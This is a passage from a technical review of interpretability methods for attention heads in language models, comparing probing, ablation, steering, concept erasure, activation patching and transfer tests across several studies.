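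The classification task was very easy. Of the model's 1,152 heads, 650 classified all 40 validation examples correctly for the "Hope this helps!" instruction, and between 643 and 745 did so for each of the other four instructions. A head could have scored perfectly just by carrying some trace of the added words.

Inference-time intervention then had to pick 48 of the 650 heads tied for first place. If ten of those heads were good places to intervene and the method broke ties at random, it would include fewer than one of them on average. A larger validation set might break some of the ties, since a probe with a true accuracy of 98% still has a 45% chance of classifying all 40 examples correctly. But it would still rank the heads by how well they reveal the presence of an instruction, not by how well they make the model follow it.

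Steering the 48 heads never produced the required ending, but probe-based selection may not be to blame. Every other method that changed the model's internal activations also scored 0% on this instruction, including methods that don't choose heads. Putting the instruction in the prompt did work. The required ending was an exact sentence, and adding one fixed vector may be a poor way to produce it, no matter where the vector is added.

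The average over all five instructions is more informative. Inference-time intervention succeeded 3.2% of the time, the same as no steering, while four methods that steer the residual stream succeeded 38% to 39% of the time. Like inference-time intervention, one of the four used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, so this kind of direction could work in the residual stream even though it failed at the chosen heads. However, the methods used different steering strengths, and Cai and colleagues didn't try other sets of heads.

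On some other tasks in the same benchmark, the probe-chosen heads did no worse than the alternatives. In one, Gemma-2-9B had to decide whether to use a software tool, ask for missing information or explain that it couldn't help. Inference-time intervention, which chooses heads by probe accuracy, raised its success rate from 38.7% to 44.8%, about the same as the better residual-stream methods.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) compared heads chosen for their class separation with heads chosen at random. They trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target number. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The model writes out its attempts and can go back when one fails. It finds a correct answer 71% of the time.

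Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUC of about 0.94 near the end of the model's working. The researchers then steered the heads whose average outputs differed most between correct and incorrect attempts. On 512 problems, this had no consistent advantage over steering randomly chosen heads.

No choice of heads or direction consistently helped, so this result doesn't show that class separation is a bad way to choose heads. In one comparison on 256 problems, the best vector corrected five answers and spoiled three, even though the researchers had optimised it directly to make correct answers more likely. If no available vector improves the answers, even a perfect ranking of the heads can't improve them. The model also had only 22 heads, so random groups would often include some that separated the classes well. It is far smaller than a large language model, and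 the researchers didn't ablate its heads.

### Heads that represent a concept and heads that restore an answer

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two rankings in four large language models without relying on steering. Its measures were related to ablation and probing but not identical to them. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" and "cold" for opposites, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. The prompts covered seven relations, each in three formats: English questions, questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

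They first ranked the heads by activation patching. They mixed up the examples in a prompt so that it no longer showed the relation, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Unlike ablation, this tests whether a head can help the model answer correctly when the prompt lacks the information it needs.

For the other ranking, they used representational similarity analysis. They measured the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then checked whether pairs with the same relation were more similar than pairs with different relations. A head ranks high only if its outputs group the prompts by relation despite differences in format.

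The next table shows how many heads were in the top $K$ of both rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect $K^2/N$ shared heads in a model with $N$ heads.

| Model | Heads | In both top 20s | Expected by chance | In both top 100s | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
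| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top-20 lists are almost entirely different. The top-100 lists also differ in most of their heads, but they share three to seven times as many as expected by chance, so the rankings are somewhat related. Part of this overlap may reflect depth, because both methods tended to rank heads in similar layers highly. Two lists drawn at random from the same third of a model's heads would share three times as many heads as two lists drawn from the whole model. Most heads also had a patching effect close to zero, so the order beyond the first few dozen may be mostly noise.

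A low similarity score doesn't mean that a linear probe would fail. Suppose a head has two output entries. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the format, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the relation. Two prompts with the same relation but different formats have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{(10,1)\cdot(-10,1)}{101} = -0.98$$

while two with the same format but different relations have a similarity of 0.98. The similarity analysis would find that the head groups prompts by format, but a probe could read the relation perfectly from the second entry.

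Something similar may be true of the heads that patching picked out. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats. Their outputs grouped by relation within the multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the same relation were almost perpendicular between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. A probe trained on all the formats might still identify the relation well, so the small overlap in the table probably overstates how much patching and probing would disagree.

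Opiełka and colleagues also checked whether patching favoured format-specific heads only because the replacement outputs came from prompts in the same format. They repeated the patching in the 70-billion-parameter model with outputs from a different format. For each of the six combinations of formats, the new top five included one to four of the original patching heads and none of the top five heads from the similarity ranking.

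The heads from the similarity ranking could still affect the model when the researchers amplified their outputs. One prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding these heads' combined outputs from English prompts about opposites raised that probability by 49 percentage points, and adding their outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised it by 35. For the heads from the patching ranking, outputs from English prompts raised it by 56 points, but outputs from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model write an opening bracket.

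So a head can look unimportant under patching and still be useful for steering. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the relation for other heads to act on, or might belong to a backup mechanism. Testing either idea would require removing these heads, both alone and together with the heads found by patching.

### What can be said about frequency?

These studies don't report the percentage of heads on which probing and ablation disagree. Only Yan and Yao probed and ablated the same heads in a large language model, and they covered one model, five related labels and a quarter of the heads. They repeated part of their steering work in a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but don't report a comparison with probe-chosen heads there. The steering results are weaker evidence of how often the rankings disagree, because steering can fail when the heads are right but the direction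 or strength is wrong. Researchers who propose a new way to choose heads also have a reason to report cases where the old way does badly.

Still, disagreement must sometimes be common. Cai and colleagues found 650 heads with perfect probes for one instruction. Even if a quarter of the model's 1,152 heads (288) mattered for following it, at least 362 of the 650 would not. This minimum doesn't depend on which heads matter or how they are ablated.

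The rate of disagreement also depends on which ranking one starts from. For improper certificate validation, probes reached at least 65% accuracy on 960 of Llama's 1,024 heads. Suppose ablation shows that 256 heads matter. Only 64 heads fall below 65%, so at least 192 of the 256 (75%) must be among the 960. But at most 256 of the 960 (27%) can matter. A researcher who probed the heads that matter under ablation would therefore find that the methods mostly agree, while one who ablated the heads with high probe accuracy would find that they mostly disagree.

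Path traversal shows the opposite pattern. No head reached 65%, so by that standard no head is decodable but unused, and the probe misses every head that matters.

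## How can one test whether the model uses what the probe found?

One can change only the part of a head's output that the probe reads and check whether the model's answer changes. This is a more direct test than comparing ablation and probe rankings, because those two scores may concern different parts of the output. Ablating a head removes everything it carries, including constants and information unrelated to the label, so a head can score highly on both measures even if the model doesn't use the separation that the probe found.

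The table lists four such tests, from the least demanding to the most demanding.

| Test | What the researcher changes | Main comparison | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The part of an activation along the readout directions, or the part outside them | The same swap in random directions | The answer depends on that part |
| Erase | The directions from which a probe can predict the label | Removing as many random directions | Later computation needs something in those directions |
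| Patch | The label's value, copied from another input | Patching the whole activation | Changing the label here changes the answer to match |
| Transfer | The head output, moved to a prompt that asks for something else | Outputs from prompts with the same task or the same answer | The head carries a signal that works in a new context |

### Swapping the part that the answer reads

For a last-layer head, the readout direction $r$ splits the output into two parts:

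$$o = \frac{r\cdot o}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r + o_\perp$$

If we ignore layer normalisation, only the part of the head's output along $r$ affects the logit difference. A researcher can replace that part with its value on an input that has the other label and keep $o_\perp$ unchanged. If the logit difference moves towards the other answer, the separation reaches the model's output. Head 3 in the earlier worked example fails this test because its output is $(s, 0)$ and its readout direction is $(0, 1)$, so the whole separation lies in $o_\perp$.

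In earlier layers, later heads and MLPs can also use $o_\perp$, so the researcher has to run the model. Peng and Nuchged (2026) did this in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* with five models that take recorded speech as input. The models classified each speaker as sounding happy, sad, angry or neutral. Their average accuracy across two collections of recordings was 47%, while the accuracy of a linear probe on the residual stream at the answer position was 75%.

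Part of this gap arose after the information had reached the answer scores. Fitting a new decision rule to the models' scores for the four options raised accuracy by 3 to 21 percentage points. One cause was a constant bias toward certain options, like the offsets in the counting transformer. Adding a fixed correction, estimated without labels, to each option's score made the models' written answers 1 to 14 points more accurate.

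To find out whether the models used the rest of the information, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. They changed the residual stream $h$ on one recording to

$$h + P_S(h' - h)$$

where $h'$ is the residual stream on the other recording and $P_S$ keeps only the part in a chosen four-dimensional space $S$. One space contained the directions that the output matrix uses to score the four options. Another contained the best directions for decoding emotion outside that space, and a third contained random directions outside it.

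Swapping the readout-aligned part changed answers more often than the random swap did, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points. Swapping the decodable part outside the readout changed answers at most 2.1 points more often than the random swap, and the difference was distinguishable from zero in only five of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Yet a probe restricted to three directions from this second part identified the emotions of new speakers with 48% to 95% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

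The readout-aligned swap is almost certain to work near the end of a model, because the output matrix reads those directions. The small effect of swapping the outside part is more informative, but that swap covers only four directions, and the model may use emotion information spread over many more. The effect also depends on the layer. In one model, Qwen2-Audio, swapping the outside part at layer 20 moved answers towards the other recording's emotion as often as swapping the readout-aligned part did, but the effect was close to zero at layer 16 and faded again nearer the output.

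In Phi-4-MM, swapping the readout-aligned part changed some answers, but not reliably to the other recording's emotion. So it helps to count how often the answer matches the swapped-in information as well as how often it changes.

These experiments edit the whole residual stream at one position, so they don't show what any single head contributes. Making the same swap on just one head's output would show that head's contribution.

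### Erasing what the probe reads

Erasure starts from the directions that the probe reads, rather than those that the model reads, as the swap does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's final representation of each word and measured how well the model could still predict the word. If the model uses the property, its predictions should get worse.

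They removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. Removing directions can damage the model regardless of what they encode, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test, where it could see the word it had to predict.

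| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
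| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085, $p = 0.871$). But with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real relationship. Raw accuracies are also hard to compare when guessing is 86% accurate on one property and 11% on another. If we rank the properties by how much the probe improves on guessing, the correlation with the damage rises to 0.77. That isn't significant either, and it may arise because INLP removes more directions for properties with more labels.

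The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can ignore decodable information. Probes detected them far better than guessing, but erasing them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers. When they repeated the test with the target word hidden, as in most of BERT's training, erasing the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden.

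### Erasing less of everything else

INLP removes much more than the property. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the damage from INLP was not evidence that BERT used the property.

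The two-class case shows why INLP needs so many steps. Let $\Delta\mu$ again be the difference between the class averages. After INLP removes a probe's direction $w$, the averages still differ by

$$\Delta\mu - \frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Removing the probe direction $w$ eliminates the difference in class means, $\Delta\mu$, only if $w$ is parallel to $\Delta\mu$. The best probe uses $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which usually points in a different direction because it accounts for the noise. A new probe can then use the remaining difference, so INLP has to remove another direction.

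Mean projection removes $\Delta\mu$ itself, so the averages coincide after one step. With more than two classes, it removes the direction from each class's average to the average of all the others. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages coincide, but it changes the activations as little as possible. With two classes, it replaces a head output $o$ with

$$o - \frac{w\cdot(o-\mu)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}\,\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

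where $\mu$ is the average output. It uses the best probe's direction to estimate the label and then subtracts that much of the class difference. Once the averages coincide, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess under the usual training losses, although a nonlinear one might.

The next table shows BERT's word accuracy after each kind of removal. Each random column uses the same number of directions as the method to its left.

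| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Mean projection and LEACE pass the random-direction control for all three properties. Their effects are also much smaller than with INLP, since erasing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points instead of 85. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries because the original data weren't available.

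A second control checks whether the erasure removed only the intended property. The researchers give the model the correct labels as extra input and retrain its output layer. Accuracy should then recover if losing that property caused the drop. It recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE for every property, but only to 87% for grammatical relations after INLP. Retraining can itself improve accuracy, which makes full recovery weaker evidence that the erasure removed nothing else.

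For a last-layer head, LEACE changes the logit difference by

$$-\frac{w\cdot(o-\mu)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}\;r\cdot\Delta\mu$$

On average, this removes exactly the class-dependent push, $\tfrac{s}{2}\,r\cdot\Delta\mu$. If the separation is perpendicular to the readout direction, the change is zero on every input. Unlike zero ablation, LEACE keeps the head's constant part, and unlike mean ablation, it keeps most of the other information in the output. It therefore matches a probe better than removing the whole head does.

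Erasure, like leave-one-out ablation, can miss a head's role if other heads carry copies of the label, so the researcher would have to erase the label from all the likely substitutes at once.

### Erasing information that guides attention

The bracket-closing transformers that Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained show how the choice of intervention affects the result. Sharma and colleagues could recover three quantities at each closing bracket:

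- the nesting depth, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 over the string "([{}])";
- the distance between brackets in the tree that describes how they are nested;
- the position of the most recent bracket still open, which determines the right answer.

Erasing the probe's directions for depth had almost no effect, as described earlier. Erasing a few directions for distance also had almost no effect, although erasing the same number of random directions did substantial damage. By the standard of amnesic probing, there is no evidence that the models needed depth or distance at that point.

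The open bracket's position did matter, since blocking attention to it destroyed accuracy on distant pairs. But the comparison between the three quantities isn't quite fair. The researchers read this position from the attention weights instead of fitting a probe, and blocking attention to a token removes everything the head would have taken from it. The model may also have used depth and distance just before the point in the residual stream where the researchers erased them, since both seem to help the second-layer head find the right bracket.

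The attention result also held in a small model trained on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, with up to three distracting phrases between them. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model had apparently learned a different solution.

### Splitting a probe into features

A probe's direction may combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to respond deceptively to simple factual statements with "True" or "False", and studied an existing probe for truth in the model's residual stream.

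They used a sparse autoencoder to break the residual stream $h$ into features with directions $d_i$ and strengths $f_i$. The probe's score then becomes approximately

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by $|w\cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe, and separately by how strongly the logit difference between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in $f_i$. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

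Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features that ranked highly on both lists, which flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 54 such features flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, even though those features had the largest effect on the probe's own score. Removing random sets flipped 1%. Every answer was still either "True" or "False", so the flips didn't come from the model failing to follow the format.

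Part of the gap between shared and probe-only features comes from how they were selected, because the gradient estimates the effect of removing a feature. The gap was also smaller when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

The ranking by $|w\cdot d_i|$ may also understate how useful the probe is, because a feature can align closely with the probe but almost never be active, and so contribute little to the probe's score. When the researchers chose 16 features using both alignment and activity, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. So a probe can help find features that matter, but its weights alone are a poor way to choose them.

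### Changing the label instead of removing it

If erasing the directions makes the model perform worse, the model was using something in them, though not necessarily the label. A more specific test is to change the label's encoded value and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use what a probe finds, using relations such as "Paris is part of France". The researchers found a direction for each larger category, then subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category 75% of the time, and the edit made the new category more likely than the old one in 56% of cases. Random changes of the same size did so in 0.14%.

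But directions that decoded well didn't always control the answer. For animals and other organisms, the directions in Qwen3 14B identified the right category 80% of the time but changed the prediction as intended only 12% of the time. For research topics, they changed it as intended less than 20% of the time in all four models tested. Sakata and colleagues included only relations that the models got right in a multiple-choice test, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain these failures. The strength or form of the edit could explain them, as it could when steering heads chosen by their probes.

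Activation patching avoids the need to choose a strength, because it takes the new value from another input. To change only what lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the head output $o$ with

$$o + \bigl(v\cdot o' - v\cdot o\bigr)\,v$$

where $o'$ is the head's output on the other input. If the answer changes, it is tempting to conclude that the model normally uses what varies along $v$.

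### How a patch can create a pathway

That conclusion can be wrong. Take head 3 again, whose output is $(s, 0)$ and whose readout direction is $(0, 1)$. It never affects the choice between the two answers. Now patch it along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, copying from an input with $s = +1$ into one with $s = -1$. The calculation gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

The head now adds 1 to the logit difference. The patch reads the label from the first entry, which doesn't affect the answer, and writes it into the second, which normally never changes. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the second entry "dormant", because it could affect the answer but doesn't vary in ordinary use. Patching the whole output would expose the problem, because it would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the logit difference unchanged.

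They found this in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied. They searched for a direction in an MLP's activation that carried information about which name came first. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

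| What the patch copies | MLP activation | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part that the MLP's output matrix can't read eliminated most of the effect, and copying the whole activation slightly increased the right name's lead. In the residual stream, the three results were similar, which suggests that the model uses that direction. For the residual stream, "later components" means the three name mover heads, because almost any direction can be read by at least one later head.

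The same thing can happen in a last-layer head, where every direction perpendicular to $r$ is disconnected from the choice between the two answers. Finding a direction by optimising the answer is especially risky, because the optimisation favours any direction that changes the answer, including one that activates a dormant pathway.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that such results are illusions. Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions. Wu and colleagues argue that inputs naturally vary along directions that later components can't read, so even a direction that the model uses can have an unreadable part.

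Their main example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used to explain the problem. It turns a number $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third entry carries the number. But if we split its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ into a readable part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and an unreadable part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, patching with only the readable part has a fifth of the effect of patching the full direction. Copying from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this measure the test rejects a direction that the network uses.

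The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the readable part shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and rescaling the readable part to that length gives an output of 5, so the third entry passes the test. But the suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ then passes too, because this network has only one readable direction. The example therefore shows that the test can miss bad directions, not that it wrongly rejects good ones. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the suspicious direction and the third entry is artificial in this network, since rotating its middle layer swaps them.

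Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that halving the lead is a large effect for one component, because several components usually contribute to the answer. Under either interpretation, there is little evidence that the intact model gets this information from the MLP, because copying the MLP's whole activation didn't move the answer towards the other name. The activation could still contain two effects that usually cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely for so many MLPs.

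### Patching heads together

In their reply, Wu and colleagues looked for the same information in the attention heads of the layer where it appears in the residual stream. Patching the best direction in any one head never changed the model's preferred name. Patching a direction across the heads together could change it, and leaving out head 6 or head 10 weakened this effect most. But patching those two heads together changed the preference in fewer than 20% of cases, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output.

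A single head can fail a patching test because its contribution is too small to change the answer by itself. Measuring the logit difference would make partial effects easier to see. Testing heads in groups can also help, for the same reason as in ablation.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, give an example of heads that do pass. They studied the same name task in Pythia models early in training, when the models wrongly preferred the repeated name. They used separate prompts to choose a set of heads that seemed to cause the mistake. They then changed only the value vectors those heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, taking the new values from a prompt with the other name there.

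This leaves the attention weights unchanged. If a head gives that position a weight of $A$ and the position's value vector changes from $v$ to $v'$, the head's output changes by exactly $A(v' - v)$. In all four models tested, the heads' contribution then supported the substituted name, and the right name's lead over the strongest alternative increased by 0.21 to 0.97. This is better evidence about what the heads carry than a drop in performance after removing them, because the direction of the effect depended on the name supplied.

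### Moving the head output to another prompt

Patching usually compares prompts that differ in one detail. A head's output may work there but not in a different context. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads carry a signal that could tell the model which calculation to perform. The study used three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and looked for four kinds of evidence:

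- Necessity: removing the head harms one type of task more than the others.
- Decodability: a probe can identify the task from the head output.
- Repair: after ablation, restoring the head's original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer: moving the output to a prompt that asks for a different calculation changes the answer accordingly.

The tasks covered arithmetic, number comparison, number properties, dates and times. In the time task, the model had to say what time it would be some hours before or after a given time. Removing five selected heads in Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by no more than 0.486 on any other type. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it during the answer repaired 6%.

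Although this looks like a head that helps the model work out what to do, patching its output changed the model's general context without transferring addition. Quirke moved the output from a question about adding hours to a matching one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209. It rose more, by 1.338, in a control that used an output from a differently worded question with the same calculation as the target. Unrelated and impossible answers also became more likely.

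This is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where its output is an average of information from individual tokens. Replacing that output changes much of what later layers receive about the words in the question, regardless of what the question asks.

The table shows the six individual heads whose output, when restored on the prompt, repaired most of the damage. L8H11 means layer 8, head 11, counting from zero.

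| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, properties of numbers | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | No clear advantage over the controls |

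None of these heads passed the transfer test. Quirke counts all six as decodable, but some of the evidence comes from probes that read five heads together and identified only the general type of task. For Mistral's comparisons, such a probe was 91% accurate, but a probe on L8H1 alone identified the particular comparison only 4% of the time. For dates, the five-head probe was 93% accurate, while a probe on L25H12 alone identified the particular question type 56% of the time. Heads that carry little information about the requested operation can't be expected to transfer it, so these are weak examples of decodable information that fails to transfer.

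A probe of Llama's L28H19 identified with 92% accuracy which property of a number the question asked about, and removing the head caused selective damage. But restoring its output on the prompt repaired less than 1% of that damage, while restoring it during the answer repaired all of it. Copying the prompt outputs of this head and four others into the model's run on another question changed the answer only 1.3% of the time. The head appears to help produce the answer after the model has determined what to do.

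### What a failed transfer leaves open

A model can use a head's output even if that output does not work in every context. For example, the heads that Opiełka and colleagues found by patching produced almost perpendicular outputs for the same relation in different formats. Other heads also still carry the target prompt's original instruction and may outweigh the changed head. Transfer is therefore a demanding test of whether a signal is reusable, and failing it is only weak evidence that the model does not use the signal.

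Quirke tried to check the method by moving signals that were known to work. One was a function vector, an average activation that represents a task. Adding it to the residual stream raised Qwen's success rate on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify which comparison to make. Adding the same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The transfer tests on heads were similarly hard, because the target prompt already asked for another calculation.

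The other check used a small two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract. The model developed a compact signal for the requested operation in only one of three training runs. In that run, changing the signal overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. This test changed the residual stream instead of a head's output, so it doesn't show that the method would have detected a transferable signal in the heads of the larger models.

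A further experiment in Qwen tested whether the first operation in calculations such as $(a+b)\times c$ could be changed. A probe could easily tell addition from subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts either way, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 11%. The experiment tested only one direction at one layer, so the model could still use a signal that is spread over several places or differs from problem to problem.

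The full set of transfer controls covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, with only 25 questions per task. Before concluding from a failed transfer that the signal is absent, researchers would need to find a head known to carry the requested operation and show that moving its output can override an explicit instruction to do something else.
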